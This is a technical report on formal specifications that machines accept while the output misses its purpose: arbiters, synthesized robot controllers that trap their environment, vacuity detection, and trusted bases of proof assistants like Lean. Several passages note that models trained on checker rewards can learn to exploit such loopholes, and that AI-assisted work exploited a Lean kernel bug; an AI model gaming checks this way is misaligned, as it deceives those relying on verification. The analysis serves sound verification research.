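# Documented cases of formal specifications satisfied in unintended ways

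## Formal specifications and how an output can meet one without serving its purpose

A formal specification states a requirement in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can decide or prove whether an output meets it. The output may be a circuit, a program, a robot controller or a mathematical proof. Engineers and mathematicians use such specifications because ordinary language is open to interpretation and testing covers only the situations somebody thought to try. However, the machine checks the output only against the formal text. If that text does not fully capture what its writer wanted, an output can meet the specification and still be useless. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) write in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* that an automatically constructed system is "only as good as its input specification".

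### A rule for an arbiter

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, among several clients. A client that needs the bus raises a request signal and waits until the arbiter raises a grant signal. The arbiter is the running example in *Reactive Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2018), a set of lecture notes. Researchers have also automatically constructed an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, an open industrial standard for communication between the blocks of a chip. The simplest arbiter has one client, one request signal r and one grant signal g, and the requirement is that every request gets a grant.

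To make that exact one needs a notion of behaviour. Time runs in steps. At each step every signal is on or off, and a trace is the endless list of these settings, step after step. A specification sorts all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones; Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, simply identifies the specification with the set of allowed traces. Nobody writes out such a set by hand, since it is usually infinite. Designers describe it with a formula, often in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs. Three of its operators are enough for the arbiter:

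- X p ("next") holds at a step if p holds at the step after it.
- F p ("eventually") holds at a step if p holds at that step or at some later one.
- G p ("always") holds at a step if p holds at that step and at every later one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. A system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce satisfies the formula, whatever the system's clients do. The system therefore fails if it mishandles even one of the infinitely many possible sequences of requests.

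The remaining piece is implication, "if r then F g", written r → F g. It is false in exactly one case:

| Request at this step | Grant now or later | r → F g |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | true |
| no | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| yes | yes | true |

In the top two rows, the premise is false and the implication still counts as true, which newcomers often find strange. The arbiter shows why logicians define it this way. The full rule is G(r → F g), which means that at every step, if there is a request, a grant comes then or later. The G requires the implication to hold at idle steps too, so if a false premise made it false, every arbiter would break the rule at the first step without a request. But the convention also means that if no request ever comes, the rule holds even if the arbiter never grants the bus.

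The operator F sets no deadline, so an arbiter that answers each request after a million steps satisfies G(r → F g). No finite period of observation can show that an arbiter has broken this rule, since the grant may still come. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point this out for rules of this kind in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. A designer who wants prompt answers can write G(r → X g) instead, which requires the grant at the next step.

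With a second client, the arbiter must also never grant the bus to both at once, written G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". It then cannot answer both clients promptly when they ask at the same step. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012), which describes a tool for constructing such systems, handles this by assuming that the clients never ask together, G ¬(r1 ∧ r2). A condition like this on the environment, meaning everything outside the system, is called an assumption, and what the system must do in return is called the guarantee. The whole specification is then "assumption → guarantees", and the table applies again. Bloem and colleagues observe that this standard form counts only one outcome as bad, the one in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and does not distinguish among the other three.

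### Checking an arbiter and constructing one

Checking starts from a finished system. A program called a model checker negates the rule, which for the single client gives F(r ∧ G ¬g), meaning that at some point a request arrives and no grant ever follows. The program turns this formula into an automaton, an abstract machine that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule, and searches the combined behaviour of the arbiter and the automaton for an endless run that the automaton accepts. Such a run is a counterexample, a concrete sequence of requests that the arbiter mishandles. If there is none, the arbiter satisfies the rule.

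Synthesis is the automatic construction of a program, circuit or controller from a specification. It is called reactive synthesis when the result must keep responding forever to any possible sequence of inputs, as an arbiter must. The classic method treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the inputs and tries to break the rule, while the other picks the outputs and tries to keep it. A strategy that always wins for the second player is the finished arbiter. If no such strategy exists, the specification is unrealizable and the tool has nothing to return. Synthesis takes more computation than checking, and in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Finkbeiner and Klein think the comparison is a little unfair, because some short formulas have only enormous implementations.

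Usually, however, many strategies satisfy the same specification. For the single client, the simplest arbiter keeps g on forever. It needs no memory and its output doesn't depend on r, but it satisfies both G(r → F g) and G(r → X g). With two clients, every request must eventually be granted, and the clients must never hold the bus at the same time. Finkbeiner and Klein show two machines that satisfy this specification. One issues a grant only when a request is open, and a cruder one keeps granting the bus to the same client until the other requests it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add a third, which strictly alternates grants between the clients regardless of requests.

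The same formula matters more in synthesis than in checking. An engineer who designs an arbiter by hand knows its purpose, and a gap in the formula causes harm only if the design happens to fail that purpose in a way the formula allows. A synthesis tool has only the formula, and its algorithm fills in whatever the formula leaves open by some other criterion, such as using the fewest internal states. The user gets a working system but, as Kress-Gazit and Torfah note, no information about how the tool filled in the unspecified parts.

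A specification that is too strict is therefore much easier to notice than one that is too loose, because the tool fails on the first but still produces an output for the second. To rule out the alternating arbiter, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing "if" into "if and only if", which gives G(r1 ↔ F g1) and the same for the second client. They say this makes a careful arbiter more likely. By the definitions above, the new formula is too strict. Suppose the first client makes no request at step one and makes one at step two. Because it made no request at step one, the formula forbids any grant to it from then on, but its request at step two requires one. No arbiter can satisfy both conditions, and a synthesis tool would report this. They wanted to rule out grants without an earlier request, which takes a different formula.

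### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. Here the specification is the statement of a theorem and the output is its proof. For the arbiter, the user would define the circuit as a mathematical function and then state that, for every sequence of requests and every step with a request, there is a grant at that step or a later one. The proof derives this statement from axioms, which are propositions the user accepts without proof. The kernel, the small core of the software, checks each step of the proof against the axioms and the rules of the logic and decides whether the proof is valid. The software also includes a great deal of automation that helps users find proofs. According to *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), nobody needs to trust this automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof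 it produces. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, similarly distinguishes finding a proof from verifying one, and this distinction explains why people are willing to accept proofs from a language model they do not trust.

Readers of a verified result still have to trust its trusted base, which is every component that must be right for the result to mean what it says. The idea comes from computer security, where Rushby introduced the "trusted computing base" in 1981, according to the survey *QED at Large* (2020). Some writers use the term for the kernel alone, but real projects depend on more than that. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a formalized result in algebra, requires readers to trust Lean's kernel, the three axioms on which Lean's mathematical library rests, and two published results that the project takes as further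 axioms. Readers must also trust Lean's compiler and interpreter, because 25 large computations run outside the kernel. Finally, they must trust the formal statement of the theorem, with its four short definitions.

The statement is on that list because no kernel can check that it means what its writer intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the account of a large collaborative project in Lean, says that a correct, verified proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless. Whether a proof is accepted also depends on the checking set-up around the kernel, which comprises the front end, scripts, permitted axioms and, where someone trains a model on the results, the reward code. Lean's editor, for instance,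 puts its double check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on has only a placeholder for a proof. To detect the placeholder, the user has to ask Lean which axioms the theorem depends on.

### Where acceptance and purpose part

An output can gain acceptance and miss its purpose at six places, which the arbiter and the proof assistant between them cover.

- The assumptions: an arbiter owes nothing once they fail, and sometimes it can make them fail, like the system in Bloem and colleagues that never grants and so leaves its client no way of behaving as assumed.
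- The trigger of a rule: "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment" holds, as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) notes, in any system that never produces a request.
- What the specification leaves out: no part of the two-client rule ties a grant to a request, and the alternating arbiter is the result.
- The translation from informal to formal: if a proof assistant's definition of multiplication is wrong, to take an example from *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, then a theorem proved with it is not about multiplication.
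- The checking set-up: Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) has a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 with check marks beside a nonsensical proof, owing to a fault in a string-handling function outside the kernel.
- The kernel: Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair of a bug through which a malicious program could get a proof of "False" accepted, and from "False" every other statement follows.

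In the cases involving the assumptions, the trigger, the omissions and the translation, the output meets the formal specification, and the specification is at fault. In the cases involving the set-up and the kernel, the output does not meet the specification, but the software reports that it does. A better checker fixes only the second kind of failure, because even a flawless kernel would accept the theorem about the wrong multiplication.

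### What counts as a case, and as what kind of evidence

This report uses "unintended satisfaction" for a case in which a machine accepted an output as meeting its specification, but the output does not do what people wrote the specification for. Acceptance may mean that the formula holds, that a proof checker reported success, or that a program passed its tests, which a machine can also decide. An output that is caught violating its specification is an ordinary bug and does not count. An unrealizable specification does not count either, because it yields no output.

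Whether an output serves its purpose is harder to settle than whether it meets its specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if nothing that satisfies it is wrong by the user's intent. They conclude that completeness has no formal definition, because intent is not part of the formula. Evidence of purpose therefore has to come from the designer's account, the informal theorem, or the fix that developers later made. Some cases remain arguable. Strict alternation is a good way to share a bus if an unused grant does no harm, but it is a fault if, for example, each grant wakes a sleeping processor. Kress-Gazit and Torfah claim only that strict alternation is "not necessarily what the user intended".

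Cases also arise in different ways, which affects what one can infer from them. Some arise in ordinary search, when a synthesis tool, a solver or a language model looks for an output that meets the specification and finds one that happens not to serve its purpose. The search doesn't favour loopholes as such, so the rate of these cases measures how often loose specifications let bad outputs through by accident.

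Other outputs come from models trained with rewards from a checker. An "accepted" verdict reinforces whatever produced the output, so a model that hits a loophole once by luck can learn to use it regularly. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether optimization finds loopholes, though each also depends on the details of its training set-up.

Some flaws were demonstrated deliberately, including the Fermat "proof" and a second bug in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found the second bug with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July 2026. Such demonstrations prove that a flaw existed, but they don't show how often a system that was not looking for flaws would run into one. The flaw may also matter little in practice. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that an attacker able to use Hulin's bug already had more direct ways to get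 a bad proof accepted.

Now that AI models help with searches, it can be hard to tell a deliberate demonstration of a flaw from the result of an ordinary search. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it relied on the kernel bug that Lean 4.32.2 fixed. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. The disproof is a demonstration if Kumar asked the model for a flaw in Lean, but if he asked it for mathematics, it is a result of ordinary search and much more worrying.

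## Synthesized systems that satisfy a rule by breaking its assumptions

An arbiter no longer has to meet its guarantees once its client has broken an assumption. This is fair if the client misbehaves on its own, but the client reacts to the arbiter's actions, and some arbiters leave it no way to behave as assumed. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player is injured. The coach can work hard to win, or can get out of the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

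Synthesis tools accept systems that force their environment to break an assumption because they treat synthesis as a game between the two. The environment picks the inputs, and it wins only if the resulting trace keeps all the assumptions and breaks a guarantee. Otherwise the system wins. A strategy for the system has to win against everything the environment might do, but it can win by forcing the environment to break an assumption as well as by delivering the guarantees.

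Forcing the environment to break the assumptions made about it makes sense if the environment is an enemy, but Bloem and colleagues point out that it is often the rest of the same design. When engineers build a large system in parts, the assumptions for each part summarize what the other parts do. A part that forces the others to break those assumptions satisfies its own specification but makes the whole system fail.

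### An arbiter that never grants

Bloem and colleagues give a specification for one client with a request signal r and a grant signal g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

GF r means that the client makes infinitely many requests. W is "weak until", so ¬r W g holds if r stays off until g comes on, or stays off forever if g never does. The second assumption therefore means that after making a request, the client does not make another before it receives a grant. The guarantee is a grant at the step after each request.

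Now take the arbiter that keeps g off forever, and go through what the client can do.

1. If the client never makes a request, GF r is false.
2. If it makes its first request at, say, step 5, no grant comes at step 6 and the guarantee is broken. From step 6 on, the second assumption forbids a new request until there is a grant.
3. If the client obeys and stays silent, it never makes another request, because no grant ever comes. GF r is false.
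4. If the client asks again, the second assumption is false.

An assumption fails in every case, so the implication is true and the arbiter satisfies the specification without ever granting the bus.

The arbiter that keeps g on forever is just as simple and does what the designer wanted, but a tool that looks for the smallest solution could return either one. The always-on arbiter also works without the assumptions, so their only effect in this specification is to let the arbiter that never grants pass, and deleting them would rule it out. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) recommends removing each assumption in turn and checking whether the specification stays realizable, which would find this problem. When several clients compete for the bus, though, the designer may need some assumptions to get any arbiter at all.

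### What GR(1) specifications block

Much of the work on synthesis for robots and controllers uses a restricted form of specification called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. The restriction brings the worst-case cost down from doubly to singly exponential. A GR(1) specification has six parts:

(initial assumptions ∧ safety assumptions ∧ liveness assumptions) →ₛ (initial guarantees ∧ safety guarantees ∧ liveness guarantees)

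Initial parts describe the first step. Safety parts have the form G ψ, where ψ may involve only the current step and the next one. Liveness parts have the form GF ψ, meaning that ψ happens infinitely often. Unlike a liveness violation, a safety violation happens at a definite step.

Under the strict implication →ₛ, the system must not break the right-hand side before the environment has broken the left-hand side. In practice this constrains the initial and safety parts. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) states that in slugs, a widely used GR(1) tool, the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its initial and safety assumptions, even if the environment breaks a liveness assumption later.

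Under strict implication, the arbiter above loses because it breaks G(r → X g) at step 6, before the client has done anything forbidden. In another example, from Ehlers and Raman, a system must keep a signal that shows whether an odd or even number of certain events has occurred. The environment may raise a flag only while the signal shows "odd", and must raise it at least once in any two steps. Under ordinary implication, the system can falsely show "even" for two steps in a row, leaving the environment with no legal move, but strict implication makes the system lose for showing a false count. The example is realistic because designers often add such bookkeeping signals to express properties that GR(1) cannot state directly.

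Bloem and colleagues then change one letter in the arbiter's guarantee, from G(r → X g) to G(r → F g). A grant must now come eventually, and no longer at the next step. The arbiter again never grants. The client asks at step 5 and waits. At step 6 the arbiter has not broken its guarantee, since the grant may still come, and the same is true at step 7 and at every step after that. Over the whole infinite trace the client has made only one request, so GF r fails, and the arbiter wins even under strict implication. (The formula is not literally in GR(1) form, but designers can convert it with an extra variable.)

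Strict implication rules out a system that breaks an initial or safety guarantee while the environment still meets its own initial and safety assumptions. The system can still observe every safety guarantee forever, give up on a liveness guarantee, and make it impossible for the environment to meet a liveness assumption. It can also use moves that its safety guarantees allow to force the environment to break a safety assumption, after which all the guarantees lapse, including the safety ones.

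The guarantees also lapse if the environment breaks a safety assumption on its own. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a synthesized system may stop serving planes altogether, because its specification is satisfied once the assumption is broken.

### Robots that trap other robots

The example in Ehlers and Raman has two robots in a small grid of cells. The synthesis tool controls the primary robot, which must go back and forth between the lower-left and lower-right cells. The environment controls the secondary robot, which may never move onto the primary robot's current cell. The primary robot may not choose the cell that the secondary robot is about to enter. To keep the robots from blocking each other forever, there is also a liveness assumption that when they are next to each other and the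 primary robot does not move, the secondary robot eventually will.

The specification is realizable, and the system can win from every position inside the grid. Ehlers and Raman then added the guarantee GF(false), which no system can meet, and solved the game again, so that the system could win only by making an assumption fail. It could still win from some positions. In three of the cells, the secondary robot cannot move if the primary robot stands immediately to its right. This violates the assumption that the secondary robot will move, so the primary robot no longer has to visit the two corners. Ehlers and Raman warn that a synthesized controller can exploit this, though their example does not include a controller that did.

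They repaired the specification by weakening the liveness assumption so that it is also satisfied whenever the robot is in the top row of the grid. With this change, blocking the secondary robot there no longer releases the primary robot from its duties. The specification was still realizable, and when they repeated the analysis, they found no position from which the system could force a violation.

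The same idea repairs the arbiter. The new assumption, which replaces GF r, is that infinitely often either the client makes a request or a request is still waiting for its grant. A client can always keep this assumption by making a request when none is pending and otherwise waiting. An arbiter that never grants now fails the specification, because the client can keep all its assumptions while its request waits.

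*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a controller that slugs produced for a robot in a maze with three columns and two rows. Because of walls in the outer columns, the robot can change rows only in the middle column. It must visit the upper-left and lower-right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle shares the maze and is assumed to visit the lower-left and upper-right corners infinitely often. This assumption is enough to make the task possible, because the obstacle must keep clearing the middle column. A sensible controller would make the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross.

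In the strategy slugs synthesizes, the robot waits until the obstacle has gone to the upper row, then moves into the lower-left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the robot never has to go to the upper-left corner. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column and stays there. Strict implication makes no difference, because the robot breaks only liveness guarantees. Ordinary search produced this unintended solution, with no instruction to look for a loophole, and the maze is small enough that the designer's intention is clear.

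### Well-separation and anomalous controllers

In all these examples, the system can make the assumptions about the environment fail. Specifications with this defect are called non-well-separated, a concept that goes back to work by Klein and Pnueli and by Maoz and Ringert. Conner and colleagues describe a test, taken from this literature, that keeps the environment's side of the specification and replaces the system's. The initial and safety guarantees become "true", so they forbid nothing, and the liveness guarantee becomes "false", so no system can meet it. If the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach, it must be forcing a violation of the assumptions, and the specification is not well-separated. The test also distinguishes whether the system can force the violation from the start, whatever the environment's first move, or only from some later state, and whether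 the assumption that fails is an initial, safety or liveness one. It can then reduce the assumptions to a minimal set responsible for the problem.

The test is stricter than the one Ehlers and Raman used because it discards the safety guarantees, which theirs keeps. For example, the assumptions of the arbiter with the next-step guarantee G(r → X g) are not well-separated, since an arbiter that withholds grants can make them fail. Under strict implication, however, no arbiter gains anything by doing so. A failed test therefore indicates a weakness in the specification, but does not show whether a given controller exploits it.

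Majumdar and colleagues write that tools such as slugs "regularly" produce controllers that violate assumptions. They build such tools, so their judgement is some evidence of how common the problem is, but it is not a measured rate.

*Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals* (2013), by D'Ippolito, Braberman, Piterman and Uchitel, addresses anomalous controllers, which meet their specification by making its assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues report that the paper defines two standards for the controller instead of the specification. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A best-effort controller may do so, but only where no other controller that achieves the guarantees could have avoided it. Suppose a robot must guard a cell by standing in it permanently, and the specification assumes that a second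 robot visits the same cell infinitely often. Every controller that guards the cell breaks the assumption, so it can be best-effort but not assumption-preserving, and the fault is clearly in the specification.

They also offer a check for the designer to run before synthesis. If the environment can achieve the assumptions regardless of what the system does, every synthesized controller is assumption-preserving. A tool can decide this by swapping the roles of the two players and testing whether the assumptions are realizable. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it excludes many natural assumptions about a partner that hold only if the partner gets some cooperation.

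### Assumptions that the environment can always keep

Brenguier studies a stricter condition, which must hold throughout the play and not only at its start. An assumption is ensurable if, after any finite history that could still be extended to satisfy it, the environment has a strategy that guarantees it. He proves that, for a broad class of specifications that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic, the ensurable assumptions are exactly those that do not rule out any strategy of the controller. An assumption that does rule out a strategy creates a loophole, because the controller can play that strategy, which makes the assumption fail and the specification hold trivially.

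Good assumptions of this kind are hard to find. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from a simplified version of a specification they had found hard to analyze while formalizing hardware designs. Every request must eventually get a grant, and there must be no grant in the step after a cancel signal or a grant. No system can satisfy this, because the environment can send cancel at every step. Assuming that the environment never sends cancel makes the specification realizable, and the system cannot cheat by breaking this assumption because the environment can always keep it. But the resulting system would simply ignore the cancel signal, which is surely not why the designer included it. A better assumption is that after a request, there is eventually a step without cancel unless the grant has already come. This also makes the specification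 realizable, so recognizing that the first assumption is wrong requires knowing what the cancel signal is for.

Chatterjee and colleagues automate the search for assumptions that the environment can realize and that restrict it as little as possible. A unique weakest assumption does not always exist, and finding the smallest set of liveness restrictions is NP-hard, so they compute a set from which no restriction can be removed. Brenguier's algorithm finds an optimal ensurable assumption in exponential time, but there may be infinitely many optimal ones.

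Other tools for repairing unrealizable specifications compute a way for the environment to defeat every controller, add an assumption that forbids it, and repeat until the specification becomes realizable. The added assumptions can contradict each other, in which case no environment can satisfy them and any system meets the specification. In *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) counted how often this happened in 24-hour searches on six specifications, comparing an older breadth-first search with their own, which drops assumptions that have become redundant.

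| Specification | Breadth-first: sets tested | of these contradictory | Minimal: sets tested | of these contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBA bus, 2 masters | 279 | 39 | 463 | 11 |
| AMBA bus, 4 masters | 315 | 42 | 658 | 2 |
| AMBA bus, 8 masters | 287 | 10 | 455 | 0 |
| Lego-sorting robot | 723 | 0 | 1,251 | 0 |
| Self-balancing robot | 1,980 | 401 | 2,139 | 173 |
| Humanoid robot | 2,734 | 19 | 3,558 | 5 |

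A contradictory set of assumptions is the worst case of assumptions that cannot hold. The older search encountered such sets on five of the six specifications, and they made up about a fifth of everything it tested for the self-balancing robot. The algorithm rejects them because it accepts a solution only if some trace satisfies all the assumptions. This condition is much weaker than requiring that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. The assumptions of the arbiter that never grants pass this check, since they hold whenever the arbiter grants freely.

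### Changing the game instead

A designer can also keep the assumptions unchanged and have the tool build a system that cooperates with its environment. The most direct way is to construct the system and the environment together, so that they jointly satisfy the whole specification. Bloem and colleagues object that the resulting system is guaranteed to work only with that one environment. Suppose the first of two processes must raise a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and the second must repeat the signal one step later. Full cooperation could produce a first process that signals every third step and a second that signals one step after it on a fixed schedule, without reading the first process's signal. If an engineer then replaces the first process with one that signals every second step, which its specification allows, the second process violates its own specification.

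Assume-guarantee synthesis, introduced by Chatterjee and Henzinger, requires each process to meet its specification with any partner that meets its own. This rules out the blind process and leaves the one that reads the signal and copies it. However, there may be no solution even when the two processes could cooperate. In the example, this happens if the second process must also signal at least every second step, because it then depends on the first process being more active than its specification requires.

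Wiltsche (2018), in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, describes a naive formula that requires each of two robots to keep its part of a communication protocol only if the other does. If neither robot keeps its part at the beginning, the formula allows both to do anything.

Cooperative reactive synthesis, as Majumdar and colleagues describe it, first looks for a strategy that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. If none exists, it looks for a system that meets its guarantees when the environment cooperates "in the right way". The user then has to work out what cooperation the system needs.

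Majumdar and colleagues use a single form of cooperation. They require a strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite stretch of play the environment must still have some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions. The parked robot fails this requirement as soon as it settles in the corner. The system must still deliver its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. In the maze, their algorithm produced the sensible robot.

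No additional guarantee written in temporal logic could have had the same effect. In one possible play, the obstacle stays in the upper-right corner forever and the robot stays in the lower-left one. The robot that slugs built could produce this trace, but so could a robot that would have left the corner if the obstacle had come near. A temporal formula is true or false of a trace, so no formula can be true for one robot and false for the other here. The robots differ only in how they would respond to a different play, so the requirement has to go into the synthesis algorithm.

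In theory, the new algorithm needs little extra computation. The usual GR(1) algorithm finds the winning positions by repeatedly enlarging and shrinking sets of positions in three nested loops until nothing changes. The new algorithm adds a fourth. The known bound for this type of computation is n to the power of d/2, with the exponent rounded up, where n is the size of the game and d is the number of alternating loops, so the bound is n² for both algorithms. The method protects only liveness assumptions and relies on an environment that will keep its assumptions if it can. Some realizable specifications have no non-conflicting strategy, in which case the user gets no system.

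Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches in 2014, before this algorithm existed. They scored each on whether the systems it produces are correct, meet their guarantees as far as possible when assumptions fail, still try to meet them when success can't be ensured in the worst case, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. No approach met all four criteria.

### Work from 2026

Conner and colleagues build supervisors for robots, which choose the robot's next action each time an action succeeds or fails. Their test cases are a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. Because actions can fail, the specification has to cover retries, and they compared different ways of writing that part. When one version, Fair-Outcome, was combined with a memory of which actions had yet to complete, the specification could be realizable and still produce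 a supervisor that entered a cycle from which it could never reach its goal. Within their computing budget, only one version, which used a different retry rule and no such memory, gave usable supervisors in all six comparisons.

Conner and colleagues trace these failures to two causes: specifications that allow an action to fail repeatedly, and assumptions that can be violated along some traces. This section concerns only the second cause, so their result is evidence that realizability is a weak test, but less clearly evidence about forced violations. Their remedy works for both causes. After synthesis, a program checks the strategy for deadlocks, protocol breaches and states from which the goal is unreachable, and a confirmed defect stops the process before a robot runs the strategy. A well-separation check only gives the designer a diagnosis. The audit is practical, but it needs an explicit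 goal to check against, and Conner and colleagues say it does not establish that a strategy is non-conflicting.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) covers the case where, after deployment, the environment does something that the assumptions exclude. It aims to revise the specification so that it allows the new behaviour and is still realizable. According to the problem statement, replacing all assumptions and guarantees with "true" is a trivial solution. Every system satisfies that specification, so the method also has to preserve as much of the original as possible.

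Language models have started to write circuits in place of synthesis tools. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering, write the circuits, and a model checker then checks them. To make the check easier, the paper splits it into one problem for each guarantee, of the form "all the assumptions imply this guarantee". Because these problems all have the same premise, a circuit that forces an assumption to fail passes every one of them, whether a synthesis tool or a language model produced it.

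## Systems that satisfy a rule by never triggering it

A system can also satisfy a rule without doing the intended work, even when its environment meets every assumption. Many rules apply only after some event, and a system that controls the event can prevent it from ever happening. For example, a controller that copies blocks of memory might turn on a signal s when it starts a transfer and a signal d when the transfer is done. The rule G(s → F d) requires every transfer that starts to eventually finish. A controller that never starts a transfer satisfies this rule whatever the rest of the machine does.

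Satisfying a rule by never triggering it is usually called vacuous satisfaction. Beatty and Bryant, who first described the problem, called it antecedent failure, the antecedent being the "if" part of an implication. An arbiter cannot avoid a rule about requests in quite this way, because a request is an input and the arbiter cannot stop a client from making one.

### A test for vacuity

The standard test covers every part of a formula, not just the "if" part. A part, or subformula, affects the formula in a given system if replacing it with some other formula can change whether the system satisfies the whole formula. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some subformula does not affect it.

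There are infinitely many possible replacements, but if the subformula occurs only once, one replacement is enough. The rarer d is, the harder it is to satisfy G(s → F d), so the hardest replacement for d is "false". If the rule still holds then, it holds with anything in place of d. This replacement turns the rule into G ¬s, meaning that no transfer ever starts. The rule also gets harder as s becomes more frequent, so the hardest replacement for s is "true", which gives GF d. Here is the test on four controllers, each of which behaves the same way whatever its inputs:

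| Controller | G(s → F d) | G ¬s | GF d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts a transfer, keeps d off | true | true | false | vacuous |
| Starts transfers, keeps d on all the time | true | false | true | vacuous |
| Copies a block every ten steps, forever | true | false | true | vacuous |
| Copies one block, then idles forever | true | false | false | not vacuous |

The first controller does nothing and the second has a meaningless "done" signal, so the test correctly flags both. But it also flags the third, which works well. That controller finishes a transfer every ten steps anyway, so the condition s makes no difference to the verdict. The fourth controller passes the test even though it is almost useless.

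When a signal occurs more than once in a formula, testing only its extreme values, always true and always false, may not show whether the signal affects the result. In G(r1 ↔ F g1), "if and only if" combines two implications, and r1 is the premise of one and the conclusion of the other. Making r1 true more often makes the first harder to satisfy and the second easier, so neither extreme is the hardest case. *LASA* (2025) restates a theorem about this problem for CTL, a logic whose formulas specify whether a property must hold on all runs of a system or only on some. Deciding whether a subformula affects the result is co-NP-complete when the subformula occurs more than once, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

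When a system passes the test, the strengthened rule fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample that shows the engineer a run in which the original rule is triggered and satisfied. For the fourth controller, the counterexample to G ¬s is a run in which a transfer starts and, because the original rule holds, also finishes. Such a run is called an interesting witness.

### Vacuous results in industrial verification

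The best-known figure for how often this happens comes from hardware model checking at IBM. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), by Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, reports that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new design. Trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

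The figure summarizes their experience and does not come from a controlled count. It shows that a "true" from a model checker was weak evidence at the start of a project. It does not show that a fifth of the designs were useless, since a formula can pass vacuously because the engineer's model of the environment never sends the input that the rule is about. The designers knew what their designs were for, so the figure measures human mistakes in designs, formulas and models, not how often a synthesis tool would produce a vacuous solution.

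The IBM method was efficient but covered only a restricted set of properties. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended vacuity detection to more expressive logics and examined each formula in finer detail. They also showed that testing the individual signals in a formula is enough. If a larger part does not affect the verdict, then neither does any signal inside it, because changing the signal is one way of replacing the part. The transfer rule therefore needs two extra runs of the model checker, one for s and one for d. By 2021 most commercial vacuity detectors used Kupferman and Vardi's definition.

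Later authors were more cautious about what a vacuous result means. Purandare and Somenzi wrote in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that such results "often" signal problems, and that Kupferman and Vardi had not addressed whether their closer examination was practical and useful. Ben-David and Kupferman later observed in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that engineers find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless. They suggest ranking the results by how likely the strengthened rule is to hold on a random trace. If coin flips set every signal at every step, a transfer is certain to start sooner or later, so G ¬s has probability 0. The signal d is certain to come on infinitely often, so GF d has probability 1. A system that satisfies G ¬s is therefore much more suspicious than one that satisfies GF d. This ranking separates the idle controller from the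 one that copies a block every ten steps, but it does not separate the latter from the controller that keeps d on all the time, since both satisfy GF d and neither satisfies G ¬s.

The test still appears in work such as *LASA*, which has language models write security properties for chips and explains the test with the example of a system in which nobody ever sends a request. The test seems at least as useful for formulas that a model writes in bulk as for those an engineer writes one at a time, since nobody may have thought hard about whether each trigger in the model's formulas can occur.

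### Rules that leave only vacuous solutions

Some specifications can be satisfied only by systems that never trigger them. Suppose s means that a transfer starts and d means that the "done" signal is on. One engineer requires G(s → X d), so that each transfer finishes in one step. Another requires G(s → X ¬d), so that the signal is always off just after a start and the other components can detect the change. No controller can meet both requirements after starting a transfer, but a controller that never starts one satisfies both. A synthesis tool would report success and return the idle controller.

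If s were an input, the same two rules would be unrealizable, and the tool would report that. Control over the trigger therefore turns a conflict that the tool would have reported into one that nobody hears about. (A theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other holds in the same empty way.)

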